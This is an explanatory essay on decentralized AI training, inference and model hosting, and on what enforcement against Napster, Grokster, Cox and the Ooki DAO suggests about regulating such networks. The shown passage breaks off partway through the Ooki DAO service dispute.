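# What enforcement against decentralized protocols suggests about governing distributed AI training and inference

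## What are decentralized AI training, inference and model hosting?

Decentralized AI is a loose term for building, running or sharing AI models on computers that belong to many independent people and firms, rather than in a large AI company's own data centers. Training produces a model, inference uses the finished model to produce answers, and hosting puts the model's files where other people can download them. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules in software that lets them work together without permission from a central server. Many of these networks are also permissionless, meaning anyone who follows the rules can join without approval or an identity check.

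People build such networks partly to reduce the control a few large companies have over AI. The networks matter to governments because most plans for regulating AI assume there is a company that officials can send orders to, and a permissionless network may not have one. Courts and agencies have faced this problem before with file-sharing networks, a trading protocol and a cryptocurrency mixer, each of which was said, to some degree, to have nobody in charge. How they found someone to hold responsible, or failed to, is the closest available evidence of how enforcement against similarly designed AI networks might go.

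### Why training usually happens in one place

A language model is a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, computers run a batch of text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next word, calculate a small correction to every weight (the gradient), apply the corrections, and repeat the process. One chip is far too slow, so developers divide the work among thousands. The usual method is data parallelism, in which groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model, process different text, and pool their corrections so that the copies stay identical.

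The pooling ties training to a data center because it happens at every step, and each message is about as large as the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) lists what a data center supplies to make this practical: identical chips, links that carry tens to hundreds of gigabytes a second, and a stable stock of hardware under one owner. Stability matters because the chips work in lockstep, so one failure stalls all of them. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs (the graphics processors on which most AI runs) and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. An owner can replace a failed chip and resume from the last saved copy of the model, but nobody can do that with a stranger's gaming PC that has gone offline.

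Home internet connections make the problem much worse. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, calculates that it would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek v3, a model with 671 billion parameters, by ordinary data parallelism over household links that upload at 60 megabits a second. Each exchange of corrections would take about eight days, and the run needs about 235,000 of them.

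### How low-communication training works

The solution is to exchange less data, less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), which Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. In each round, all sites start with the same weights, and each trains alone on its own text for many steps, which Epoch AI calls inner steps. The sites then combine their work in a single outer step.

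*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple version of the arithmetic. θ denotes the shared weights at the start of a round, and θᵣ denotes the weights that site r reaches after its inner steps. Site r sends out only the difference, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ. All the sites average these differences into a single Δ and move to θ − αΔ, where α is the step size. With α = 1, the new shared weights are the average of all the sites' weights.

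Douillard's team found that sites could take up to 500 inner steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold. Developers can also shrink each message by sending numbers with fewer digits (quantization), or by sending only the largest changes (sparsification) and carrying the remainder over into the next message. Lidin and colleagues combined these methods with 30 inner steps per round and compressed each message more than 146-fold, so each site sent over 4,000 times less data than it would have by sharing full corrections at every step.

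When sites train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies does not fully recover the lost quality. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight reduces quality about as much as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates, naively by its own account, that a run with 10,000 sites would need six times the computation of a centralized one.

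DiLoCo also requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, so each site needs substantial hardware. Lidin and colleagues expected every participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz says that renting these costs about $50 an hour and that almost no one can join on those terms. The alternative, pipeline parallelism, cuts the model into consecutive slices and gives each participant one. Participants then have to send intermediate results over the internet for every batch of text, so developers compress those too. Avraham and colleagues compressed them by a factor of about a hundred. Their company, Pluralis Research, trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters this way over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly consumer GPUs. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the run reached 63% of the efficiency of a data center. No contributor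 held the whole model at any point, which complicates any rule that depends on who possesses it.

### Distributed and decentralized training

Two very different kinds of project use the same techniques, and writers on AI policy often treat them as one. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed separate names for them in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one central entity coordinates a run across several distant pools of computers. In decentralized training, a community supplies the computers and no central entity coordinates the run.

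Google's recent work is a clear case of the first kind. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Google owned the whole project and could have stopped it at any time. A regulator might find such a run harder to detect than one in a single building, but could easily identify the company responsible. INTELLECT-1 is an example of the second kind. The startup Prime Intellect organized it in 2024, using GPUs from many contributors.

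The second definition is stricter than actual practice. Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had built a fully decentralized training protocol by mid-2025, and they distinguish two ways that training can remain centralized. A single server may do the averaging, or an organization may decide what each GPU does and monitor it. Prime Intellect, for example, admitted only contributors it had approved. It is more useful to treat decentralization as a matter of degree, and to call a run decentralized when many independent parties contribute the computers and there is little or no central control. Such a run still tends to have a coordinator, meaning whoever starts it, sets its rules and decides which contributions count.

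### How large the decentralized runs are

Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations it takes. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1,000 times less than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold at the frontier. If both trends held, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

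Epoch AI did not expect that to happen this decade, because it doubted that volunteers and small firms could gather enough chips. It estimated that Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and the largest collaborative computing effort so far, would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak rate, roughly the scale of GPT-4's training. The hardware behind Bitcoin is worth some $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Decentralized networks might therefore have room to grow by 30 to 3,000 times.

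The trend has not held in the year since. Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues finished in March 2026, is the largest permissionless run to date. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, it used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is within the range Epoch AI had already reported. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, so it used about 700 times less computation than Covenant-72B. No larger finished run seems to have appeared by early December 2026. One year is weak evidence, since a single large project could restore the trend. Epoch AI puts Grok 4, the largest run in its published estimates, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about a thousand times more than Covenant-72B. Grok 4 dates from 2025, so the gap today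 is probably wider.

The quality of the models is consistent with these numbers. Covenant-72B scores about the same as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as the sort of model users would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

### Running and hosting models on other people's machines

Inference is easier to distribute than training because the weights no longer change, so the machines don't have to keep their copies in sync. In BigScience's *Petals*, an early example, each volunteer loads part of an open model, and a user's request passes through the volunteers' machines in turn. It runs Llama 2 70B at up to 6 tokens a second, which is slow but just enough for a chatbot. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a newer, more flexible system that runs a model on the user's own computer if it fits, and otherwise sends the request to another machine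 or splits the model among several. Commercial networks pay the people who run the individual computers, called node operators, for the use of their hardware.

Some training now resembles inference. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a problem and the developers adjust it toward the attempts that scored best. Most of the work is producing the attempts, which scattered machines can do separately. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train its INTELLECT-2 model.

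These networks depend on open weights, which are a model's learned numbers, published for anyone to download and run. Developers usually post them on a public site. Hugging Face, the best-known one, hosts Covenant-72B under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, change and share the files. A host can take down its page, but it cannot recall copies people have already made.

Most open models worth running come from companies with ordinary data centers. Petals, for example, offers Llama, Mixtral and Falcon, and a single organization trained each of them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones. For now, then, someone who wants a strong AI model outside any company's control has much more to gain from hosting and inference networks than from decentralized training. However, Kryś and colleagues say that serving a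 large model to many users still takes expensive specialized chips, mostly in data centers.

### Some legal terms, and the four cases

In a civil suit, one party asks a court to find that another has harmed it. The plaintiff needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence (University of Texas at Austin, *Differences between Civil and Criminal Trials*). The usual remedy is money, though a court can also order the defendant to stop. A regulator's civil action works in much the same way, except that the plaintiff is a government agency enforcing a statute. The agency can seek fines and bans but not prison sentences.

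Only the government can bring a criminal charge, and it has to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, a much heavier burden than in a civil case. According to U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*, a conviction can lead to prison, a fine and payments to victims.

Sanctions do not require a trial. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a name to a list, and Americans may then not deal with whoever or whatever is on it. The target can challenge the listing in court only afterwards. Sanctions work mostly by deterring others from dealing with the target, since anyone who ignores the list risks penalties.

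Secondary liability is responsibility for a wrong that someone else directly commits. It requires an underlying violation, so the maker of a tool is not secondarily liable if no user broke the law. In copyright, it has two main branches. Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits from infringement and has the power to stop it. Contributory liability falls on someone who helps infringement along, and the Supreme Court narrowed this branch on March 25, 2026, in a case between the internet provider Cox and the music company Sony. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, a plaintiff must now show intent, either through inducement (actively encouraging people to infringe) or through a service tailored to infringement. Serving customers whom a provider knows to be infringers is not enough. Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as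 having apparently dropped an older test that required only knowledge of the infringement and a material contribution to it. Any lesson from the file-sharing cases has to take this ruling into account.

The Napster and Grokster cases were private civil suits. Record companies sued Napster, a service for copying music from other users' computers, over its users' copyright infringement. Film studios and record companies sued Grokster, which distributed software for similar copying without Napster's central index of files. In the Ooki DAO case, a regulator brought the civil action. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group governed by the votes of its token holders, over a trading protocol. Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools users' cryptocurrency to make payments hard to trace, led to both sanctions and criminal charges. The US Treasury's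 Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) imposed the sanctions in August 2022 (Mayer Brown, 2025) and has since lifted them. A jury convicted the developer Roman Storm on one count in 2025, and *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (The Block, 2026) reports that he faces a second trial on the counts the jury could not decide.

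## Why were Napster and Grokster held responsible for what their users copied?

Napster and Grokster both gave away software that copied files straight from one user's hard drive to another's, and neither company stored the songs. But Napster kept a central list of which users had which files, and Grokster did not. Napster lost in 2001 because it knew about specific illegal copies and could have blocked them. An appeals court cleared Grokster in 2004 because the company knew less and could block almost nothing. The Supreme Court revived the case a year later based on what the company had intended.

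Copyright owners could also sue the people who did the copying, and the record industry filed thousands of such suits from 2003 on. But these suits could reach only a tiny share of users. The Supreme Court accepted in Grokster that when copying is this widespread, suing the distributor may be the only practical option.

### The Betamax rule

Both companies defended themselves with a 1984 Supreme Court case about video recorders. Film studios had sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax recorder, because some buyers used it to copy programs illegally. At most, Sony knew that some customers would break the law, and it had not encouraged them to do so.

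The Court borrowed a test from patent law, which it later summarized in its Grokster opinion (available from WIPO). If a product can only be used to infringe, a court may presume that the seller intends infringement. If the product has substantial lawful uses, selling it doesn't prove that intent, even when the seller knows that some buyers will misuse it. Sony won because most Betamax owners recorded programs to watch later, which the Court considered a fair use.

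A product passes this test if it is *capable* of substantial lawful use, whatever most people currently use it for. The Court did not say how much lawful use is substantial. Lawyers usually call this the Sony rule, but Sony was on the other side in the 2026 case described below, so "the Betamax rule" is clearer.

### Napster kept the index

*A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, describes how the system worked. A new user downloaded Napster's free program, registered a name and password, and put music files in a folder. Whenever the user logged in, the program sent the names of the files, but not the files themselves, to Napster's servers. The servers combined the names from all users into one directory, which listed only the files of people who were online at that moment.

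Every search went through Napster's servers. A user typed a title or an artist, and a server compared those words with the file names in the directory and sent back a list of matches. When the user picked one, the server sent the internet address of the computer that held the file. The two computers then connected directly and copied the file without passing it through Napster's servers.

Secondary liability requires an underlying violation, which the record companies easily showed. The trial court found that as much as 87% of the files on Napster might be under copyright, and that the plaintiffs might own or administer more than 70%. Napster argued that its users were making fair use of the music because some were sampling songs before buying them and others were downloading copies of albums they already owned. The judges rejected both arguments. The record companies' own free samples ran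 for 30 to 60 seconds or stopped working after a while, whereas Napster users got the full song permanently. Copying an album the user already owned was unlike taping a show on a Betamax, because Betamax owners kept the tape at home and anyone who listed a song on Napster offered it to millions of strangers.

Under the law at the time, a company was liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Napster argued that the Betamax rule protected it. The Ninth Circuit agreed in part, finding that the trial judge had wrongly considered only what people were doing with Napster and not what they could do with it. A network operator is not liable merely because its system's structure allows illegal copying, so the record companies would have lost if they had shown only Napster's design.

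The record companies showed that their trade association, the RIAA, had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. Napster said it had removed the users who offered them, but the same songs remained available. Sean Parker, one of the founders, had written that Napster needed to stay ignorant of users' real names because they were exchanging pirated music. The judges held that an operator who learns of specific infringing material on its system and leaves it there knows of the infringement and contributes to it.

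To find that Napster had materially contributed to its users' infringement, the judges relied on an earlier case about a flea market where vendors sold counterfeit recordings. The organizer had supplied the site and facilities for the illegal sales. Napster had done the same for illegal copying by supplying its index, without which users could not easily have found the songs.

The separate claim of vicarious liability depended on whether Napster could supervise its users and had a direct financial interest in their infringement. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that Napster knew about the infringement, and the Betamax rule was no defense.

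Napster was making little money, but the court counted future revenue, which depended on the number of users. More music drew more users, and most of the music was infringing. Napster also reserved the right on its website to close any account for any reason. The court treated this as evidence that Napster could supervise its users, and held that a company with such a right must use it to the fullest extent.

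But the Ninth Circuit also limited Napster's duty, because the system's "current architecture" limited the company's right and ability to police it. Napster's servers checked that a file was in the right format but did not otherwise read its contents, so the company could not be expected to know what was in each one. It could, however, police the index of file names. Users chose the names and sometimes misspelled them, but a name had to resemble the song's title for other users to find it.

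### What the court ordered, and the suits against Napster's investors

The 2001 Napster appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until trial, so the judges decided only that the record companies would probably win. Napster went bankrupt in 2002, and the case against it never went to trial.

The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, had ordered Napster in July 2000 not to copy the plaintiffs' music or help anyone else copy it without permission. The Ninth Circuit found this order too broad because it made Napster solely responsible for finding the infringing files. The court required the record companies to tell Napster which of their songs were on the system and in which files, and Napster then had to block access to them. Napster also had to police its index itself, within the limits of the system. According to *Summary of the Ninth Circuit’s Decision*, Patel issued a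 modified injunction along these lines in March 2001.

Napster asked to pay a royalty and keep operating. The appeals court refused, because a compulsory royalty would have forced the record companies to do business with a firm that had profited from infringing their rights.

Filtering by file name worked badly because users could get around it by misspelling a band's name. In July 2001 Patel ordered Napster to keep file transfers switched off until it had done everything feasible to make its filters effective. Napster objected that the order required more than a search of file names, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in 2002. A system's architecture therefore limits what its operator must do, but a court may require better tools once the existing ones have failed.

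After Napster went bankrupt, the copyright owners sued its financial backers. From 2003 they brought claims against Bertelsmann, a German media company that had lent Napster tens of millions of dollars, and Hummer Winblad, a venture capital firm that had invested in it and supplied its chief executive. Funding a company does not normally make someone liable for what it does, but the plaintiffs claimed that these two had taken control of Napster's operations and kept the infringing service running.

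Patel refused to dismiss the suits in 2004. She ruled that if the plaintiffs could prove the investors had effectively controlled Napster's operations, the investors could be liable. Bertelsmann then settled, agreeing to pay $60 million to Universal Music in 2006, and $110 million to Warner Music and $130 million to a group of music publishers in 2007. Hummer Winblad settled too. No court ever decided whether either investor was liable, so the suits are weak authority for the theory and better evidence of the cost of defending against it.

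### Grokster had no index to police

After the Napster injunction, developers built file-sharing programs without a central list. Seltzer, in *Peer-to-Peer and Indirect Liability*, asks whether this reaction was nefarious or just sensible risk management. Courts decided the Grokster case twice, in opposite ways, because they answered that question differently.

There were two main alternatives to a central index. Grokster licensed a system called FastTrack, in which some users' computers, called supernodes, indexed the files on the machines around them. Supernodes answered searches and passed them on to one another. StreamCast, another company, distributed a program called Morpheus, which ran on a system called Gnutella. Some versions of Gnutella had no supernodes, and a search went from one user's computer to its neighbors, which passed it to theirs, and so on. Searches and files did not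 pass through either company's computers.

Film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both firms. People had downloaded the software more than 100 million times, and the plaintiffs' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on FastTrack were under copyright. The companies disputed the 90% figure but conceded that most downloads were infringing. The plaintiffs had also notified them of 8 million infringing files, several hundred times as many as the RIAA had reported to Napster.

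Those notices did not help the plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit. In 2004 the court read the Betamax rule to mean that the distributor of a product with substantial lawful uses was liable only if it knew of specific infringements while it was contributing to them and failed to act. Napster had met that test because its servers took part in every search. Grokster's and StreamCast's contribution ended once a user installed the software. By the time they heard about a particular file, they had nothing to remove, and users could have gone on sharing even if both companies had closed.

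The vicarious liability claim failed for a similar reason. The companies did not monitor their users and had no agreed right or practical way to supervise them. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was the first file-sharing case about music piracy in which a court shielded the software companies.

For about a year, removing the index was a complete defense. The defense covered only the current versions of the software, because the trial court had left the companies' earlier conduct out of its ruling. There was some evidence that both companies had once run their own supernodes.

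### How the Supreme Court reached Grokster

The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the Ninth Circuit's judgment in June 2005, holding that the Ninth Circuit had misunderstood the Betamax rule. The Supreme Court did not find a hidden point of control in the network or claim that the companies could have stopped the copying.

Under the 1984 Betamax decision, a court may not infer a bad purpose from a product alone if the product has substantial lawful uses. The decision does not tell courts to ignore other evidence of purpose. In *Grokster*, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine of inducement, which it took from patent law and older copyright cases. A company that distributes a device with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright is liable for the infringement that follows, provided that clear statements or other active steps show that aim. Knowing about the infringement is not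 enough, and neither are ordinary business activities such as technical support and software updates.

The justices relied on three kinds of evidence, one of which was StreamCast's effort to attract Napster's users. StreamCast first gave away a program that worked with Napster's network and used it to collect the email addresses of people who might want Morpheus. An executive wrote that the company would be ready to capture 32 million users when Napster began charging or a court shut it down. One proposed advertisement included the question of where the users had gone "when the lights went off at Napster". StreamCast's chief technology officer wrote that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", because that was the best way to get into the news.

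The evidence against Grokster was thinner than the evidence against StreamCast. Grokster had put hidden codes in its website so that web searches for "Napster" would lead to it, and it sent users a newsletter promoting its software's access to popular copyrighted music. It had also distributed a Napster-compatible program called Swaptor. The Court thought the name "Grokster" was probably a play on "Napster". Both companies had answered emails from users who wanted help playing copyrighted films they had downloaded.

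It was unclear whether StreamCast ever published some of its proposed advertisements, but the Court did not think this mattered. An unpublished draft can show what a company is trying to do just as well as a published advertisement.

The second kind of evidence was that neither Grokster nor StreamCast had tried to filter or otherwise reduce the copying. StreamCast had turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of organizations it suspected of monitoring the network. The Ninth Circuit had considered the lack of filters irrelevant because, in its view, the companies had no duty to police their users. The Supreme Court thought the lack of filters supported the other evidence of intent.

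The last kind of evidence was how the companies made money. Users paid nothing, and both companies earned their income from advertisements shown while people used the software. More use meant more revenue, and most of the use was infringing. The Court said that this would not prove unlawful intent by itself, but that its meaning was clear alongside the other evidence.

In a footnote important to designers of decentralized networks, the Court wrote that failing to prevent infringement cannot make a distributor liable without other evidence of intent, so long as the product has substantial lawful uses. Ruling otherwise would come too close to overturning the Betamax rule. A developer who says nothing about infringement and builds no filter is therefore safe from this theory of liability. If the developer courts infringers, however, the lack of a filter strengthens the case against them.

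In another footnote, the Court addressed the companies' argument that any encouragement was in the past and that their current software was lawful. It replied that the wrong included distributing a tool intended for infringement, as well as encouraging infringement. A company therefore cannot necessarily avoid liability by releasing a new version and deleting the old advertisements.

The justices disagreed about whether Grokster would have been liable without the evidence of intent. According to the copy of the opinion on FindLaw, Justices Ginsburg and Breyer each wrote separately for three justices. Ginsburg thought a trial might show that the software had too little lawful use to qualify for the Betamax rule. The plaintiffs' survey had classed 75% of the files as their own works and another 15% as probably copyrighted, and the remaining 10% were unidentified. Breyer thought the evidence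 of lawful use was sufficient, and worried that a stricter test would leave inventors guessing how a court would rule. The main opinion avoided the question, so how much lawful use counts as "substantial" remained unsettled.

One weakness of inducement is that a more careful company could distribute the same software and win. The plaintiffs' best evidence came from internal emails and marketing plans, and later developers have had twenty years to learn not to leave such evidence. The theory still has some force, because a new network needs users and its founders usually have to tell people what it is good for. But it applies only to a network's promoter, and a network may not have one.

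### The settlement and the ruling against StreamCast

The Supreme Court did not find either company liable. It ruled that the plaintiffs' evidence was strong enough to go forward and sent the case back to the trial court. Grokster settled in November 2005, accepting a $50 million judgment and a permanent injunction, and stopped distributing its software.

StreamCast kept litigating, and in September 2006 the trial court ruled that it had induced infringement. The evidence was so one-sided that the judge decided the point without a trial. The plaintiffs then asked for a permanent injunction, which was harder to design than it had been for Napster because StreamCast had no index from which to delete listings. In 2007 the judge ordered StreamCast to make Morpheus reduce infringement as effectively as possible while preserving the software's lawful functions, and provided for a court-appointed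 expert to help choose a filter. The order required StreamCast to redesign its product, which the footnote says courts may not require of an innocent distributor.

### Cox v. Sony and the end of liability for knowing

The Grokster ruling left unsettled whether knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it were enough to make a company liable. Lower courts kept using the older test from the Napster case, under which they were. Record companies relied on that test when they sued Cox, an internet provider with about 6 million subscribers, for continuing to serve customers who downloaded music illegally.

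According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring firm sent Cox 163,148 notices over about two years, each identifying an internet address that someone had used to infringe copyright. Cox responded with warnings and suspensions, and a subscriber could lose service altogether after 13 notices. Yet during that period Cox permanently cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox argued that its warnings and suspensions had stopped 98% of the infringement identified in the notices.

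A jury found Cox liable for both contributory and vicarious infringement of 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion, or nearly $100,000 a work. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the mid-Atlantic states, upheld the contributory finding and rejected the vicarious one. It threw out the award so a new jury could set damages for contributory infringement alone. The Supreme Court then took up contributory liability and ruled for Cox on March 25, 2026.

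Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, left plaintiffs two ways to prove intent. They can show that the defendant induced infringement, as in Grokster, or that its service was tailored to infringement, meaning it had no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The tailoring test is the converse of the Betamax rule, which protects products capable of substantial lawful use.

Cox had done neither. It had discouraged infringement, if halfheartedly, and an internet connection has countless lawful uses.

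In 1998 Congress gave internet providers a "safe harbor", a defense against copyright claims, if they adopted a policy of cutting off repeat infringers. The record companies also argued that Congress would not have offered protection from a liability that did not exist. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that the statute creates defenses and imposes no liability of its own. Under the statute, a provider that fails to qualify may still argue that it did nothing wrong.

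Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new rule. She pointed out that the Grokster opinion had expressly left room for other forms of liability from judge-made common law. She had in mind aiding and abetting, which applies to someone who helps another person commit a wrong and intends the wrong to succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent from knowledge, as in her example of a person who hands over a gun while certain that the recipient will shoot someone with it.

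Cox did not know enough to meet that standard. A notice identified a connection, which might serve a family, a hospital or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers, so Cox could not tell which person had infringed. But Sotomayor thought that a provider with more specific knowledge might be liable, and she objected that the majority's rule would never allow it. Under that rule, she argued, a provider could sign up a customer without risking liability even if he said that his last provider had cut him off after years of piracy.

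The two opinions would treat networks that keep detailed records very differently. An operator that knows exactly which account is breaking the law could face a claim under Sotomayor's approach, but under the majority's it could face one only if it also encouraged the conduct or built the service for it. Only two justices supported Sotomayor's approach.

The record companies would have a harder case against Napster today. Their claim of contributory infringement rested on Napster's knowledge of more than 12,000 infringing files and on an index that made copying easy, and if Ochoa reads the majority correctly, those are no longer enough. The companies also could not easily show that Napster had tailored its service to infringement, because the Ninth Circuit thought the system was capable of significant lawful uses. They would need to prove inducement, and they might well succeed, because the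 trial court found that Napster promoted its site with screenshots that listed infringing files. In 2001, those screenshots counted only as evidence that Napster knew about the infringement.

Lawyers disagree about how much else will change. In Bloomberg Government's *Cox’s Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners*, the law professor Justin Hughes doubts that plaintiffs can now win by showing "willful blindness" (deliberately avoiding knowledge of wrongdoing). Another lawyer quoted there, Hengl, expects little change in online enforcement, largely because copyright owners can still pursue platforms that ignore their rights.

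The ruling will probably also make it harder to sue AI companies, social media platforms and online marketplaces over what their users do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). It has already come up in the Tornado Cash prosecution. Congress could reverse the ruling by writing a broader rule into the Copyright Act, which has never defined secondary liability.

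### What vicarious liability still covers

The Cox ruling did not change vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court declined the record companies' request to review that part of the case. The doctrine therefore still applies to a defendant who can supervise an infringer and profits directly from the infringement. It does not require intent or even knowledge, so a company cannot escape it by avoiding incriminating emails. The traditional example is the owner of an entertainment venue where musicians perform songs without permission.

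Under the part of the Napster ruling that has held up best, an operator can still be held liable for its users' copying if it keeps a searchable index, can close accounts, and earns more when illegal material attracts more users. Lawful uses of the system don't remove that liability.

However, a claim fails if either requirement is not met. Cox could disconnect its customers, but it charged a flat monthly fee regardless of what they did online, so the Fourth Circuit held that it did not profit directly from infringement. The court in the Napster case read this requirement more broadly, finding it enough that infringing music attracted users who might later bring in revenue. Under either reading, a network that charges a percentage of each transaction would face more legal risk than one that charges for membership, because its income rises with every unlawful use.

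Grokster earned advertising revenue from infringing use, so it met the financial requirement for vicarious liability. It was protected only because it could not supervise its users. The Supreme Court decided the case on inducement and did not need to examine that part of the Ninth Circuit's 2004 ruling, so the reasoning about control survived. A company can still avoid vicarious liability by designing a network that it cannot police, but it can lose that protection fairly easily. Napster was held liable partly because it reserved the right to ban users in its terms of service.

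## Can an organization of token holders be sued? The Ooki DAO case

Grokster was a company with executives and an office, so the film studios knew whom to sue. In August 2021, the two founders of a cryptocurrency trading business tried to leave no company to sue by handing their software to a DAO, an organization run by its token holders. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, fined the founders and sued the DAO. The CFTC won in 2023, but nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so the ruling is weaker authority than a contested one would be.

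### From a company to a DAO

Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner owned bZeroX, the company that ran the bZx Protocol from 2019. The protocol was a set of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run as written when someone calls them. A blockchain is a public ledger kept jointly by many computers. The protocol let anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet place leveraged bets, using borrowed money, on the price of one currency against another.

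The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022) gives the example of a trader who expects ether to rise against DAI, a token worth about a dollar. The trader deposits ether as collateral. A smart contract then borrows DAI from a pool funded by other users, exchanges it for more ether, locks that ether up, and gives the trader a token representing a bet worth five times any rise in the price. If the price falls, the contract keeps enough of the collateral to cover the loss. Users who funded the pool earned interest and received tokens that let them vote on the protocol's governance.

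bZeroX had a lot of control over the protocol, although no broker held the traders' money. Its website let people open positions with a few clicks, and by its own account it collected about $550,000 in fees. It also held "administrator keys", which let it rewrite the smart contracts, move the funds inside them and suspend trading. When anonymous traders exploited the protocol twice in February 2020, bZeroX used the keys to pause trading and withdrawals while it fixed the code.

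On August 23, 2021, bZeroX transferred the protocol and the keys to the bZx DAO, which later renamed itself Ooki DAO. Kistner had explained on a public call that the transfer was meant to ensure that when regulators asked the project to comply, "we have nothing we can really do", because the founders would have given everything to the community. The CFTC described this goal as being "enforcement-proof".

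From then on, token holders discussed proposals on an online forum, took a non-binding "snapshot" vote if there was enough interest, and held binding votes on the blockchain. They approved a budget that Bean and Kistner had proposed the day after the transfer. They also voted to compensate victims of a theft that began with a phishing attack on a DAO developer. The trading, the fees and the website continued as before.

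### Whom the CFTC counted as members

On September 22, 2022, the CFTC settled with bZeroX and its founders and sued Ooki DAO in federal court in San Francisco. The founders agreed to pay $250,000 without admitting or denying the agency's findings. They also agreed to stop taking part in the DAO, which meant no longer voting their tokens, and to cooperate in any suit against it.

The CFTC used a conventional theory of liability for the years when bZeroX ran the protocol. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal law on futures trading, someone who controls a company is liable for its violations if he knowingly induced them or did not act in good faith. For the period after the transfer, the CFTC's *Order Instituting Proceedings Pursuant to Section 6(c) and (d)* treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a voluntary group that pursues a common objective without a charter. Under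 partnership law, members of such an association are personally liable for its debts if it operates for profit. Ooki DAO charged fees and had distributed revenue to its members, so the CFTC held Bean and Kistner liable, as members, for the DAO's violations as well as the company's.

By this reasoning, the founders had made their own position worse. The owners of a limited liability company like bZeroX don't normally owe its debts, but the members of a DAO with no legal form might owe all of the DAO's debts.

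The DAO had never defined its membership, so the CFTC decided that a token holder became a member by voting on any governance proposal. Commissioner Summer Mersinger objected to this definition, among other things, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger* (2022). She imagined two token holders and a single proposal unrelated to regulation. One votes and the other doesn't, and only the voter becomes liable for the DAO's violations. Someone who voted for the DAO to start obeying the law would also become liable, so the safest course for any token holder would be never to vote.

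Mersinger also found no basis for the theory in the Commodity Exchange Act. The CFTC had taken the theory from state-law disputes between private parties, two over contracts and one over a broken leg. She thought the agency should have asked for public comment before adopting a new rule on who is liable for a DAO's conduct.

She did not object to punishing the founders, but she would have charged them with aiding and abetting the DAO. The act expressly forbids this, and the charge applies to people who know of the wrongdoing and intentionally assist it. Bean and Kistner had set up the DAO to run the same unlawful business, had announced why, and had continued to promote it. This seems the better approach, because it would have reached the people most responsible without threatening everyone who had cast a vote. But it requires evidence of what each person knew, which would have been harder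 to get if Kistner had said less in public.

### Serving papers through a chat box

A lawsuit can't go ahead until the plaintiff has formally delivered the papers to the defendant, a step called service. Ooki DAO had no address or officers, so the CFTC submitted the papers through the help chat box on the DAO's website, posted them on its forum, and asked Judge William Orrick to accept this as service.

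Orrick agreed, and four outside groups asked him to reconsider. They were the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz, the decentralized finance lobbying group DeFi Education Fund, and LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers. The groups argued that a DAO is a technology, so suing one is like trying to hold the internet liable.

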